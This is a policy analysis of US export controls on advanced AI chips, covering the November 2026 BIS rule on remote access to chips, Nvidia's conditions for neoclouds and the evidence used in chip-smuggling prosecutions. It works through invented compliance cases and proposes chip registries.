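A cloud provider's customer list may not show who uses its chips, because some customers are resellers. Larkmoor, an invented neocloud, has 10,000 chips. It rents 4,000 to Chinese companies, 1,500 to a Singapore reseller and 4,500 to customers in Europe and Japan. According to its customer list, 60% of its capacity goes to non-Chinese customers, so it meets the 51% condition. If all the reseller's customers are Chinese, the true figure is 45% and Larkmoor fails the condition, possibly without knowing it.

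The stricter condition is simpler to apply because a single Chinese customer breaks it. But Larkmoor would have to stop renting 4,000 chips openly to Chinese customers, while the 1,500 rented through the reseller would stay hidden. A total ban also gives Chinese developers more reason to rent through companies like Ansel. The looser condition at least lets a Chinese customer appear on the list under its own name.

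An auditor could test whether Larkmoor's customer list is complete. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the invoices to listed customers add up to 6 million, Larkmoor must account for the other 1.2 million as idle time, repairs or its own use, and readings from the chips could show whether they were really idle. This would expose a customer missing from the list, but not a listed customer that is buying for someone else. To find that, the auditor needs the reseller's own files, which Nvidia has no contractual right to see unless it makes Larkmoor require every reseller down the chain to accept audits.

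Nvidia has a tool for checking the chips themselves, a monitoring system called Fleet Intelligence. Cloud companies in South-East Asia must join it to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company's aim of combating "possible smuggling and diversion". This monitoring may show that Larkmoor's chips are where they should be, but it can't identify who is behind the reseller's account.

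If Nvidia passed on the 51% condition only orally, through a salesperson, neither Nvidia nor an investigator can easily prove what a neocloud promised. A signed undertaking with the customer list attached would cost almost nothing more, and if it were false, it could support a claim for breach of contract or, in some circumstances, a fraud charge.

Checks on the first buyer also lose their value when that buyer resells the chips. Stan reports that thousands of B300 chips have come up for sale since the remote-access rule took effect, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Their next owners may never have dealt with Nvidia.

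Sellers also have mixed motives for checking customers. They could be penalized for supplying a prohibited user, but turning a customer away loses a sale, and no examiner routinely inspects chip sellers' customer files the way bank examiners inspect banks'. While demand exceeds supply, refusing a doubtful buyer costs Nvidia little because another will take the chips. But The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* mentions growing questions about a possible glut next year, when each refusal could leave chips unsold.

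## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

Nvidia can enforce its conditions on neoclouds only by refusing them chips. Under US law since 19 November 2026, sending chips to a data centre abroad can also require a licence because of the final customer who will log in to them, even if the buyer and the data centre are acceptable.

### The cloud opinions and their limits

Since 2009, BIS had held that supplying computing capacity is not an export. It was responding to a company that described a service in which customers stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on loosely connected computers. The provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Renting two thousand linked chips to a developer that installs its own training code differs greatly from that service, but BIS left the opinion in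 place as the business changed. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software used in the cloud.

Under the 2009 opinion, a provider also does not become the exporter of computing results that its customer sends abroad. For AI, those results include the model's weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a separate control on the weights of some advanced models, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The government never enforced it, and the new rule deletes it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. The 60 gigabytes of weights that left Tavrin's neocloud would therefore need no licence under the new rule, whoever received them.

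The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position but not wholly reversed it. Selling computing power is still not an export in itself. The licence applies to the chips when somebody ships them or changes what they are used for.

### What needs a licence

BIS published the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its new section 744.24 covers exporting advanced chips, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. Anyone doing so needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted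 if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, which here includes Hong Kong.

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in export law, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the party knows at the time of the transaction. If a seller ships chips in January and a Chinese tenant first appears in February, the January shipment does not need a licence, but a March shipment does.

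A data centre provides computing power indirectly when its tenant rents the capacity to somebody else, so the rule can apply to the last customer in a nested tenancy. The word "for" can also bring in a client who never logs in. If Quillon, the Polish engineering firm in the first invented case, trained a model for a client in Shenzhen, the computing would be for that client. The word fits a party that directs the training run or receives the weights. An investor that only pays for the run, in return for a share of later revenue, is harder to classify.

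The headquarters test covers Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, because its parent company is in China. It would not ordinarily cover a Singapore company whose only owner is a Chinese citizen if people in Singapore actually run the group. An investigator therefore needs evidence of where executives work and make decisions, which is more useful than evidence of the owners' citizenship.

An operator can also need a licence years after the chips are delivered, because export law treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. An operator that bought chips to serve European customers would need a licence before giving Chinese customers a significant share, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The requirement also covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply here.

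Data centres inside the United States seem to fall outside the section, because chips that stay in the country are not exported and BIS describes the control as one on overseas data centres. If so, a Chinese developer could still rent chips in Ohio without the licence it would need to rent them in Johor, Malaysia. However, US investigators could compel answers from an American provider much more easily than from a Malaysian one.

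The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same security threat. But Chinese shopping and social-media companies also develop language models, and the same chips can do both jobs. An operator relying on the exception needs to know what its tenant runs, but a company that leases out bare-metal servers usually doesn't know this.

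Data centres that served restricted customers before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, and applying by then is not enough. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could limit their access to new chips but would not recover the chips they already have.

BIS will review applications case by case. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applied the same standard to some direct sales, dropping a presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip exports to China. A data centre may therefore get permission to serve a Chinese company, and its application would be a valuable record of who that company is.

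### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, summed over all the chips concerned. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold.

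It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A GB200 rack of 72 Blackwell chips, rated at 180 petaflops, has a TPP of 180,000 × 16, or 2.88 million. Four racks total 11.5 million, just under the threshold, and five exceed it.

The threshold would have treated the earlier examples very differently:

| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tavrin's 512 H100s | 8.1 million | About two-thirds |
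| INF Tech's 32 Blackwell racks in Indonesia | About 92 million | Nearly 8 times |
| The 44,820 petaflops in Apex's supplement | At least 717 million | About 60 times |

If Tavrin's sponsor were a Chinese company, that would not make Tavrin's run require a licence unless other restricted customers used the same data centre. Chains as large as Apex's far exceed the rule's threshold.

The threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at once, but not for how long. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower links between chips. On 760 chips, that run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months. A developer willing to wait that long could repeat it on rented chips without meaningfully exceeding the threshold.

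V3 is two years old, though, and the strongest models probably took far more computing to train. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ calculations a year. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size set in the rescinded US reporting rule, would take them more than ten years. So the threshold is a serious obstacle to the largest runs but only a mild one to a run like V3's.

### Demand split between sites or signatories

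The rule adds up the computing at one data centre or across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites connected closely enough to work like a single system, pooling capacity, sharing work and copying data to one another. A large cloud company's sites in one region may well meet that description, but four sites that belong to unconnected neoclouds probably would not.

If a Chinese developer had 700 H100s at each of four such sites, each site would provide 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold. Together, the 2,800 chips could supply V3's chip-hours in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, if the work divided perfectly. But sites that train a single model have to exchange their corrections, and a lasting connection between them might make them count as linked. This would be more open to dispute if the training method needed little communication. Separate jobs, such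 as training several smaller models, need no connection between sites.

Unless someone compares the operators' records, each operator sees only 700 chips and may honestly believe it needs no licence, whether or not the law requires one.

A developer could instead split the contract between signatories. Suppose three companies each rent 500 H100s in one building, all for the same Chinese developer. Each contract is for 7.9 million TPP, but the data centre provides 23.7 million to one restricted company, which is well above the threshold. The operator needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that the three companies are buying for the same developer.

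The answer is less clear if the signatories are three unrelated Chinese companies. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing used by restricted customers from everyone else's, which makes most sense if all restricted customers count together. A cautious operator would add up the three companies' computing power. Morrison Foerster also lists the threshold and the method of adding as matters for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

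### When the tenant is a reseller

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes checking whether anyone in a restricted place owns or controls part of the customer, even through other companies. An operator renting to Corran, the Malaysian company with a Japanese parent and a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder, would therefore have to look into the Chinese stake, even though Corran would not count as a restricted company under the headquarters test.

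When a cloud provider's customer is a reseller, the provider needs to check the reseller's customers as well as its owners, because those customers have indirect access to the chips. Larkmoor, the invented neocloud with a Singapore reseller among its tenants, could find that Singaporeans own the reseller and check no further. It would then not know who the reseller's customers are, which is what the licence depends on.

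If Larkmoor's 4,000 chips for openly Chinese customers are H100s, they total 63 million TPP, so it needs a licence for them regardless of what its reseller does. If it gave up those customers, whether it needed a licence would depend only on how many of the 1,500 chips it rents to the reseller were used by restricted companies. With 750 in use, the total would be 11.85 million TPP and Larkmoor would not need a licence, but with 760 it would. The reseller could therefore change whether Larkmoor needs a licence by reassigning ten chips, which it could do at any time.

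Larkmoor therefore needs more than a promise that the reseller will obey the law. It needs the reseller's allocation records, notice before they change, and the same undertakings from any customer further down that resells. A reasonable compliance file might look like this:

| Question | Larkmoor's own records | What it needs from the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the customer's group run from? | Group chart, register extracts, where the executives work | The same for each of its customers |
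| How much computing can restricted companies use? | TPP of every chip, and which tenant had it on each date | Dated allocation of its 1,500 chips |
| Is the site linked to others? | Network diagrams and scheduler settings | Any other capacity it combines with Larkmoor's |
| Who is the work for? | Signed statements of who directs it, pays and receives the weights | The same statements from its customers |
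| Does the recommender exception apply? | A description of the system, checked against job logs | The customer's description and contact details for its engineers |

Dates matter in every row, because a customer list that was correct in January does not prove that Larkmoor was below the threshold in June. If the reseller refuses to answer, Larkmoor cannot safely claim ignorance, because deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge.

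The same file would contain much of what someone tracing a run wants to know. But companies have the strongest reason to keep such a file when they are near or above the threshold, and the reseller's part of it still depends on what customers tell the reseller.

### The licence for five countries

A second licence requirement depends on where the chips go, regardless of who will use them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS describes the five as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement covers even a Malaysian cloud company with no foreign customers.

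Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. An American neocloud in Johor can receive chips without this licence, while a Malaysian neocloud there needs one. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so the American company would still need a licence to rent significant capacity to Alibaba.

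Applications and reports should give BIS dated records of who receives advanced chips in these countries. The exemption may also attract Chinese developers to American-owned data centres there, where their use would have to stay below the threshold or be licensed. A report naming the American recipient would not show who rents the chips from it.

### The case for the rule and against it

Supporters argue that training produces the same model wherever the chips are. Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument in a House debate in January 2026: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, called the rule an important step in keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China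 Was Exploiting*, 2026). BIS says models trained through remote access could support activities such as military planning, weapons development and cyber-espionage.

The argument is sound about what the chips can do, but it leaves out control. An operator can cut off a tenant in Malaysia, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a chip in Shanghai. Renting also leaves invoices and logs in countries where investigators may be able to get them. These advantages were largely theoretical when few operators had to ask who the end customer was, and they disappear for a model whose weights have already been transferred out.

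Data-centre operators have good reason to complain about the timing. Many signed contracts of five to seven years when such rentals appeared lawful, and they borrowed to buy the chips. They now have 90 days to obtain a licence from an agency whose speed they cannot control. If they fail, they must drop a tenant or risk their future chip supply, while rent and loan payments continue. They also carry the risk of misjudging a reseller's customers.

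The B300s now on resale suggest that some of the chips already have no obvious second customer. Licences for existing contracts would ease this problem but would also let some of the use that the rule targets continue.

The five governments could object that the licence treats every local buyer as a smuggling risk and gives American companies an advantage in their own markets. Malaysia can point to the re-export permits it has required since July 2025. BIS also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and the possible penalties include import restrictions and a lower export-control status. A government could therefore be penalised for failing to enforce a US rule that is not part of its own law. The case for the licence is that disputed chips have repeatedly passed through this region, and a re-export permit does not cover chips that stay in the country and serve a user abroad.

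Doubts about enforcement begin inside the US government. Unusually, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of obstructing the rule for months.

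A press release is weak evidence of an agency's motives, but Bessent's complaint supports the same interpretation. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, must now judge the licence applications and find the operators that never apply. Its main way to put pressure on operators abroad is to restrict their supply of new chips, which works well against a growing neocloud but poorly against a company that already has all the chips it needs.

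Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, made the best-known case for looser controls, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help push back their Chinese rivals. On that view, a developer that cannot rent Nvidia chips will buy Chinese ones and help their makers improve. Nvidia has an obvious interest in sales, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The speed of any shift depends on how many good chips Chinese companies can make. The rule also tries to slow their production by making it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

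A shift to training on Chinese chips inside China would also make tracing harder. A developer that does this in its own building needs no foreign landlord, lender or reseller, so most of the records described so far would not exist outside the country.

### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

Alongside the new licence, BIS made what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that had already served Chinese customers remotely. For training runs before 19 November 2026, the dispute affects whether a provider that kept no record of its end customer had a duty to keep one.

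The providers' best evidence is BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014. Wiley writes that before the rule, US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips would have needed a licence. In the January House debate, Mike Lawler, the Republican sponsor of a bill on the subject, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said that the law did not explicitly cover it. BIS calls the restrictions "new", but also a logical extension of existing controls.

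Some earlier rentals could still have been unlawful. The 2009 opinion covered a service, so it would not protect a sale that was a rental only on paper, with a Chinese customer in control of the chips. It also left in place the limits on helping weapons programmes. BIS's policy statement of May 2025 also warned exporters about training AI models for Chinese parties with military uses. A blanket claim that remote access was already illegal looks weak given this record, but a claim about a particular deployment could succeed if the contracts and logs support it.

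### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would remove some of the uncertainty by letting BIS regulate remote access directly. It defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require a licence even if nobody has shipped a chip or changed its use. The definition would also seem to cover chips inside the United States, which section 744.24 apparently does not.

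The bill also lowers the standard of fault. It covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so a provider that carelessly failed to ask about its customer might face a civil penalty even if it had no knowledge as export law defines it. Criminal liability would still require the same state of mind as it does now.

The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, as the Congressional Record shows. Senator David McCormick's matching bill had gone to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill went to the same committee, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists no later step. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

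## What chip-smuggling prosecutions have proved, and with which records

The remote-access rule is only weeks old, so there is no court record yet of what it takes to prove that a hidden customer was behind a rental. Smuggling cases are the closest guide, because prosecutors there also have to show that the company on the order form was buying for somebody else.

Six cases are public in enough detail to compare, though much of the detail is still alleged. The firmest results are guilty pleas from a Houston businessman and his company, and from a broker in the case involving the server maker Super Micro.

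| Case | Intermediary, usually also the declared user | Alleged destination | Quantity and value | Main court steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Janford Realtor, Tampa | China, through Malaysia and Thailand | 400 A100 chips exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips stopped | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston | Hao Global, Texas | China | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two more men charged |
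| Super Micro | An unnamed South-East Asian company | China | About $2.5 billion of servers bought; at least $510 million sent to China within weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two defendants at large |
| EarthMade | EarthMade Computer, California | China, through Malaysia and Singapore | More than $300 million of servers | Owner arrested, October 2026 |
| Singapore | Aperia companies; Luxuriate Your Life | Malaysia, then unknown | About $390 million of servers | Four people charged, 2025 and 2026 |
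| Taiwan | Albatron, according to press reports | China | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

### Money from the real customer

The Houston case, which officials call Operation Gatekeeper, has the clearest money trail. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, quotes the US attorney as calling Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, ordered tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips, so somebody else had to be paying. Companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong, wired more than $50 million.

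Court papers described by The Wire China show one of these payments. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 eight-chip Nvidia baseboards. The matching amounts and close dates make it hard to explain the wire as unrelated income. Ansel's bank would have seen a similar pattern when Tavrin's money arrived. In regulatory filings, one of Fortune Global's suppliers also called Fortune Global a subsidiary of a company named Shengda, which extended the trail to one more company. Shengda did not respond to questions.

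Janford Realtor, a front company in Florida, bought AI chips and, despite its name, never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The indictment lists more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That is about $9,700 for each of the 400 A100s, a plausible price for an older chip, although some of the money may have been for later orders. Fortune (2025) reports that the defendants allegedly found customers in China first, then ordered through Janford and another US company.

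EarthMade was harder to recognise because it was a working computer reseller, but its payers were unusual. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies normally charge for carrying goods, so one that pays for the goods is probably acting for somebody else. An investigator would need the shipping companies' own bank records to identify that party.

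### False statements about the end user

Singapore's prosecutors have charged three executives of the Aperia group with defrauding server suppliers, including Dell and Super Micro. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the three allegedly told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user, according to The Edge Singapore. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Yong (2026) reports that it was not clear whether they stayed there. That uncertainty would badly weaken a smuggling case, but to prove fraud, prosecutors mainly need the statement to the supplier and proof that it was false.

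A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly named a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, as the end user of Super Micro servers. He is also charged with using a corporate bank account without authorisation to move money for the company, according to Singapore Law Watch. IntelliNews' *Singapore’s chip fraud scandal has global repercussions* ties about $250 million to Aperia and $140 million to Li.

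Even this narrower charge has taken a long time. At a 2025 hearing, prosecutors said the police needed to review new documents and get replies from parties overseas, according to The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Further charges followed in April and July 2026.

A declared buyer or destination is poor evidence unless someone checks it against other evidence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore had paperwork that seemed valid when they left the United States, because exports to those countries did not need a licence then.

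### Labels, serial numbers and dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Super Micro is not a defendant. A South-East Asian company allegedly ordered servers as the end user, then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

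The buyer then had to show the servers to inspectors. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of non-working copies. EconoTimes reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. In December, on the eve of a US Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant and answered the inspectors' questions.

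A count like the one in August shows only that boxes with suitable labels are in a room. Switching on a few machines would have been a much better test. If half of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, ten chosen at random would all have been real only about once in 1,000 tries. If a tenth had been dummies, inspectors would have needed to test about 44 to have a 99% chance of finding one. The test works only if the buyer doesn't choose the sample and the inspectors watch the machines start.

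Attempts at disguise can also create evidence. In the Houston case, a US warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a company that does not exist. A made-up brand may get a box past a hurried customs officer, but anyone who looks it up will find no manufacturer. In the Super Micro case, the stickers helped prosecutors mainly because a camera recorded who moved them.

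### Messages and people who talk

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant to the Super Micro case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. The new indictment alleges diversion "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly financed the servers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide whom he was buying for. Megaspeed is not charged and says its business is lawful. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that Chang and Shao are fugitives and that Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

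The published evidence for this link is mostly text messages. Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary of the indictment and press reports, Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The order would have named the Japanese company. If the message is genuine, it also shows what the sender knew, which an invoice rarely does.

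The defendants used encrypted messaging apps. Encryption protects messages in transit, but an investigator can still read them with access to one of the phones or help from someone in the conversation.

*Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw is due in court in May 2027, before Sun is sentenced in September. If Sun testifies, he will therefore have a strong reason to please the prosecution, and his account will need support from the messages and recordings.

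In the EarthMade case, a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China. The statement covers only one order, worth $7.6 million, or about 2.5% of the total that prosecutors allege. They will need other evidence for the other shipments.

The Taiwanese case raises doubts about suppliers' files. The nine people indicted include one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026) mentions reports that the Taiwanese company Albatron was also involved. The defendants allegedly helped to forge documents that covered up the exports. A supplier's order file is usually a good check on a buyer's account, but it isn't independent if the supplier's staff helped to fabricate that account.

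### Which records would exist for rented chips

Payments from the real customer and false statements about the buyer, user or destination appear most often in these cases. A renter's payments would also leave records, but many of the physical records would only confirm that the chips were where they should be.

| Record | Cases in which it matters | If the chips were rented and never moved |
|---|---|---|
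| Orders and invoices | Houston, Super Micro, EarthMade | Yes, for the hardware and for each layer of rental |
| Statements about the end user | Super Micro, Singapore, EarthMade | Only if somebody asked the customer for one |
| Shipping papers | Florida, EarthMade, Taiwan | Only for delivery to the data centre, and they could be entirely accurate |
| Payments | Florida, Houston, EarthMade, Singapore | Yes, often repeated over months |
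| Messages | Super Micro | Yes, including engineers' requests for technical help |
| Serial numbers | Super Micro | Yes, but they would match the declared site |
| Inspections | Super Micro | A visit would find real, working servers |
| Informants and co-operating defendants | Super Micro, EarthMade | Yes, and data-centre staff could be among them |
| Seized hardware | Florida, Houston | No, because there is no illegal shipment to stop |

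When chips are rented rather than smuggled, investigators lose an important source of evidence because there is no shipment to seize. In Florida, agents stopped the last two shipments and prosecutors asked the court for 50 of the H200s. In Houston, the authorities seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash, according to The Dallas Express. Intercepted chips help to prove what a company was selling and where it was sending the goods. An investigator who interrupts a rental has only a disconnected account, and must save its logs before the provider deletes them.

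A rental leaves the provider with job and network logs, which the seller of a smuggled server never has. The Singapore charges also suggest that a tenant's false statement about who directs the work could support a fraud case, even if nobody proves which model the work produced. That depends on the country's fraud law and on whether the provider relied on the statement.

### How much the prosecutions miss

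Prosecutors bring the cases they can prove, so these six are a poor sample of smuggling in general. Suppose there are 100 schemes. In half of them, the Chinese customer wires money straight to the front company, and investigators catch one in five. In the other half, the money passes through unrelated companies first, and investigators catch one in fifty. Ten of the eleven resulting prosecutions would then show a direct wire from the customer, although only half of all schemes used one.

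Investigators may also find evidence that a jury never sees. In one of the five US cases that EconoTimes compared, a court excluded key evidence.

The prices in the case files allow a rough count of the chips. Hao Global's Lenovo order works out at about $23,000 a chip, so its $160 million would cover some 6,900 chips. EarthMade's 27 servers cost about $281,000 each. If each server holds eight chips, EarthMade's $300 million would cover about 8,500. At the same price, the $510 million of Super Micro servers held about 14,500. With the 400 chips from Florida and nearly 600 from Taiwan, the total is about 31,000. It rises to about 87,000 if the whole $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China. Neither total includes Singapore's servers, because their final destination is unknown.

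The Super Micro case makes up between about half and four-fifths of these totals, so the known trade would look much smaller if that case had stayed hidden. Another scheme of that size could still be undiscovered.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024 alone, with a middle figure of 140,000. The lower count from the prosecutions, which covers about three years, is less than a quarter of that middle figure. If the true number is near the bottom of the range, the prosecutions could account for much of the trade. Such estimates combine reported deals with assumptions about how many go unreported, so the range is wide and the selection problem remains. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covers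 an investigation that put the sales in the billions of dollars, which is consistent with either count.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). If so, Nvidia's own sales records would not show the companies that mattered most. But the Super Micro case doesn't fit that explanation, because the charges concern a co-founder of one of Nvidia's direct customers.

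Buyers' records may reveal some of the unseen trade. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases by institutions that US suppliers could not freely sell to. Public universities in China often publish tenders and contract awards, which can name the product, the price and the winning seller. An award can reveal a restricted buyer even if nobody knows how the chips reached it. It is weaker evidence of smuggling, because the seller may have bought the chips before the controls applied, and some Nvidia chips are not restricted. These records also cover only buyers that publish their purchases, and private AI companies have no general duty to do so.

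### From a smuggled chip to a trained model

The charges in these cases concern exports, false statements and money, so prosecutors can win without showing what the chips computed. Singapore media linked the servers in a Singapore fraud case to DeepSeek, but the law minister declined to speculate, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions*.

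Suppose investigators found all 74 of the Taiwanese servers running in one Chinese data centre. At eight chips each, the servers would hold 592 B300s, enough to repeat the Trinity Large run in about 114 days if the work divided perfectly among them. But the chips could instead have trained several smaller models, answered users' requests or stood idle. To connect them to a particular model, investigators would need the operator's job logs or a saved copy of the weights, both of which would be in China.

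Developers can also mix lawful and smuggled chips, so proof that a company holds some restricted hardware does not show that a given training run used it. The company that bought the chips may not be the sponsor either, because a Chinese data-centre operator can rent out smuggled servers. The investigator then has to look for the sponsor among that operator's customers.

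## Chip registries and location checks

In the smuggling cases, investigators usually learned where servers had gone from a payment, a message or somebody who talked. A chip registry, which would list every advanced chip by serial number, owner and expected location, could show them sooner that servers were missing. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne made an early case for combining such a registry with remote location checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

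### What goes into a registry

No government appears to run a registry like this yet, although chip makers' warranty files and export-licence records contain parts of one. A chip's first entry is easy to make, because the maker knows the serial number and whom it billed. Later entries depend on companies that may never deal with the maker, so each needs a second record to confirm it.

| Event | What the owner enters | Record that could confirm it |
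|---|---|---|
| Sale | Serial number, buyer, declared site | Maker's shipping file; buyer's import declaration |
| Installation | Building, rack, server, date | Data centre's delivery log |
| Resale | New owner, new site, date | Matching entry from the new owner; payment |
| Repair | Serial numbers of the old and replacement chips | Maker's warranty file |
| Scrapping | Date, reason, who destroyed the chip | Recycler's certificate listing the serial number |

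Scrapping is easy to fake in a chip registry. A data centre with 10,000 chips might lose 500 a year to faults, and if nobody checks its reports, it can also list working chips as dead and sell them. Requiring operators to return dead chips to the maker, or to an approved recycler that records each chip's number, would prevent most of this abuse. Repairs cause the opposite problem, because an honest operator that swaps a chip and forgets to record the change will seem to have lost one.

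A chip maker could run the registry most cheaply, but it might lose a customer each time it reported a lapse. A government agency such as BIS could demand entries and punish false ones. However, foreign buyers may not want the US government to have a record of where their data centres are, and spies would want to steal it. A reasonable compromise would be for the maker to keep the detailed file and for the agency to have the right to audit it. Resales between foreign companies would still be hard to follow. US export law applies to the chips wherever they go, but officials may not learn that one Thai company has sold servers to another unless one of them reports it.

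IAPS compares a chip registry to the registers that mobile networks use to refuse service to stolen phones. A phone is little use without a network, so the network can check it when it connects, but a data centre can train a model without contacting any registry, so somebody has to look for the chips.

### Auditing by sample

An auditor can start by checking the registry for a serial number listed in two places, a sale that the buyer never confirmed, or chips that one operator scrapped unusually early. The next step is to inspect the hardware. Chip companies once had employees follow a production run and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, but that is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips.

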